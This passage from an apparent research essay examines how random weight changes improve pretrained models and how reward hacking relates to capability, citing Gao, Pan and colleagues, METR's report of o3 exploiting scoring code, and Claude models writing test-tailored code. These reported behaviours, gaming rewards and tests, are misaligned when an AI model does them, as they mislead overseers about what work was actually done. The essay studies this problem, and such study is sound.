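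In the Qwen2.5 family, solution density rose steadily as the models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Small models were near a local peak of accuracy, where most random changes did harm, while large models had many better settings around them. This is compatible with the tiny local volume that Scherlis and Belrose estimated for Pythia, because they estimated the chance of guessing a trained model from the initial distribution, whereas Gan and Isola start their guesses from pretrained weights. The same guessing around untrained weights achieved almost nothing at any size.

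They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, random changes to the network hardly affected the shape of its predictions. After pretraining on waves, straight lines and several other shapes, different random changes made the network continue the curve in different ways, and some fitted a straight line much better than the original network did. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted them almost perfectly, so random changes could hardly improve its predictions.

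This suggests why good solutions can surround a model whose pretraining loss is already low. Pretraining lowers the average loss over many tasks, and weights that are good on average need not be the best for any single task. In the language models, too, the random changes mostly improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others. This specialization increased with model size.

#### Random guessing as a training method

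Gan and Isola turned the finding into a training method called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 copies of a model, each with a different random change to the weights, scores them on a small set of training problems, and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each new question, and the method returns the most common answer. With the same training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and an evolutionary method on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Keeping the top 1% of the copies amounts to only about 6.6 bits of selection per model.

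The comparison favors random guessing because the models trained by PPO and GRPO answered each question only once. Voting over 50 answers raised their accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, to about 79%. A single model chosen by RandOpt did substantially worse than the group of 50, but Gan and Isola trained one model to imitate the group with little loss of accuracy.

Better formatting explains much of the improvement too. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, RandOpt brought a model with 3 billion weights to 86.7%. Of that, 19.0 percentage points came from problems the original model had solved but formatted in a way the checker rejected. Another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong, and some of those may reflect voting rather than better weights. The gains also levelled off for the largest models and the largest numbers of guesses, so the method may not produce skills far beyond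 the original model's.

In a follow-up with fewer guesses, Gröger and colleagues made 300 random changes to each of their 18 models, kept the 20 that scored best on GSM8K, and tested those on fresh problems. In 12 of the models, some of the selected changes still helped. On average, only a fifth of the selected changes did, so good solutions are common around many pretrained models but not all.

For nine behaviours, such as answering in a certain language or style, they also measured width, meaning how far they could alter a trained change before it lost half its benefit. Random search found no solutions for behaviours in the narrowest quarter and found some for 17% of those in the widest quarter. The correlation between width and success was moderate, at 0.43. Width therefore matters more for random guessing than for gradient descent, which can follow a slope to a very small target.

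More pretraining also lets adaptation improve performance on more kinds of tasks. Gröger and colleagues applied their one-list-per-layer method to saved versions of OLMo-2-7B. With the version saved after 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the method already raised text classification accuracy from 57% to 86%. On science questions, versions saved before 105 billion tokens did no better after adaptation than always giving the most frequent answer.

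A little selection may therefore be enough to noticeably improve a large pretrained model. This makes a short training run more effective without bringing it any closer to the global optimum. It may also make unwanted behaviour easier to reach, because solution density includes all changes that raise the score, including those that exploit scoring errors. Neither paper measured how common these exploits are.

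### Exploiting flaws in the proxy

Gao and colleagues tested whether larger policies find more of the flaws in a proxy reward model by training policies with 1.2 and 6 billion weights against the same one. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization. The true reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues interpret that gap as a measure of how much a policy exploits the proxy, and by that measure the larger policy exploited it about as much as the smaller one.

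The result held for proxies with 12 million and 3 billion weights. But the experiment used only two policy sizes, one five times larger than the other, so it could easily miss a change that appears only in much more capable models.

Capability had a stronger effect in older experiments in simulated environments. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt gave RL agents deliberately flawed proxy rewards and varied the size of their networks, their training time and how precisely they could act and observe. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases the true reward fell abruptly once capability passed a threshold.

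A gradual improvement in skill can cause a sudden change like this. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.3, while an exploit earns 1 but requires ten correct steps in a row. An agent that gets each step right 88% of the time completes the exploit in 28% of attempts, so honest work earns more on average. At 90% per step, the agent completes it in 35% of attempts, and the exploit earns more. If the exploit has no real value, the true reward of the highest-earning policy drops from 0.3 to zero when per-step reliability rises by two percentage points.

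Gao and colleagues' policies wrote short answers to questions, and none of the exploits available to them required a long sequence of precise actions. Agents that write and run code have more opportunities for exploits that do, so their exploits could follow the pattern that Pan and colleagues found, even if larger models don't inflate their prose any more than smaller ones do.

Measured rates of cheating in released models depend heavily on the task and do not rise steadily with capability. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, where it could often see the scoring code, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reported that these models wrote code tailored to pass specific tests 67% and 69% less often, on average,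 than the earlier, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Comparing model generations cannot isolate the effect of capability, because developers also change the training. They may repair a flawed test, add a penalty for cheating or introduce new environments with new flaws. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

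Kaplan worries that limiting only pretraining loss would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier RL. RL's bias towards policies near the starting model protects less against cheating when that model seldom succeeds honestly, which is one reason to share the worry.
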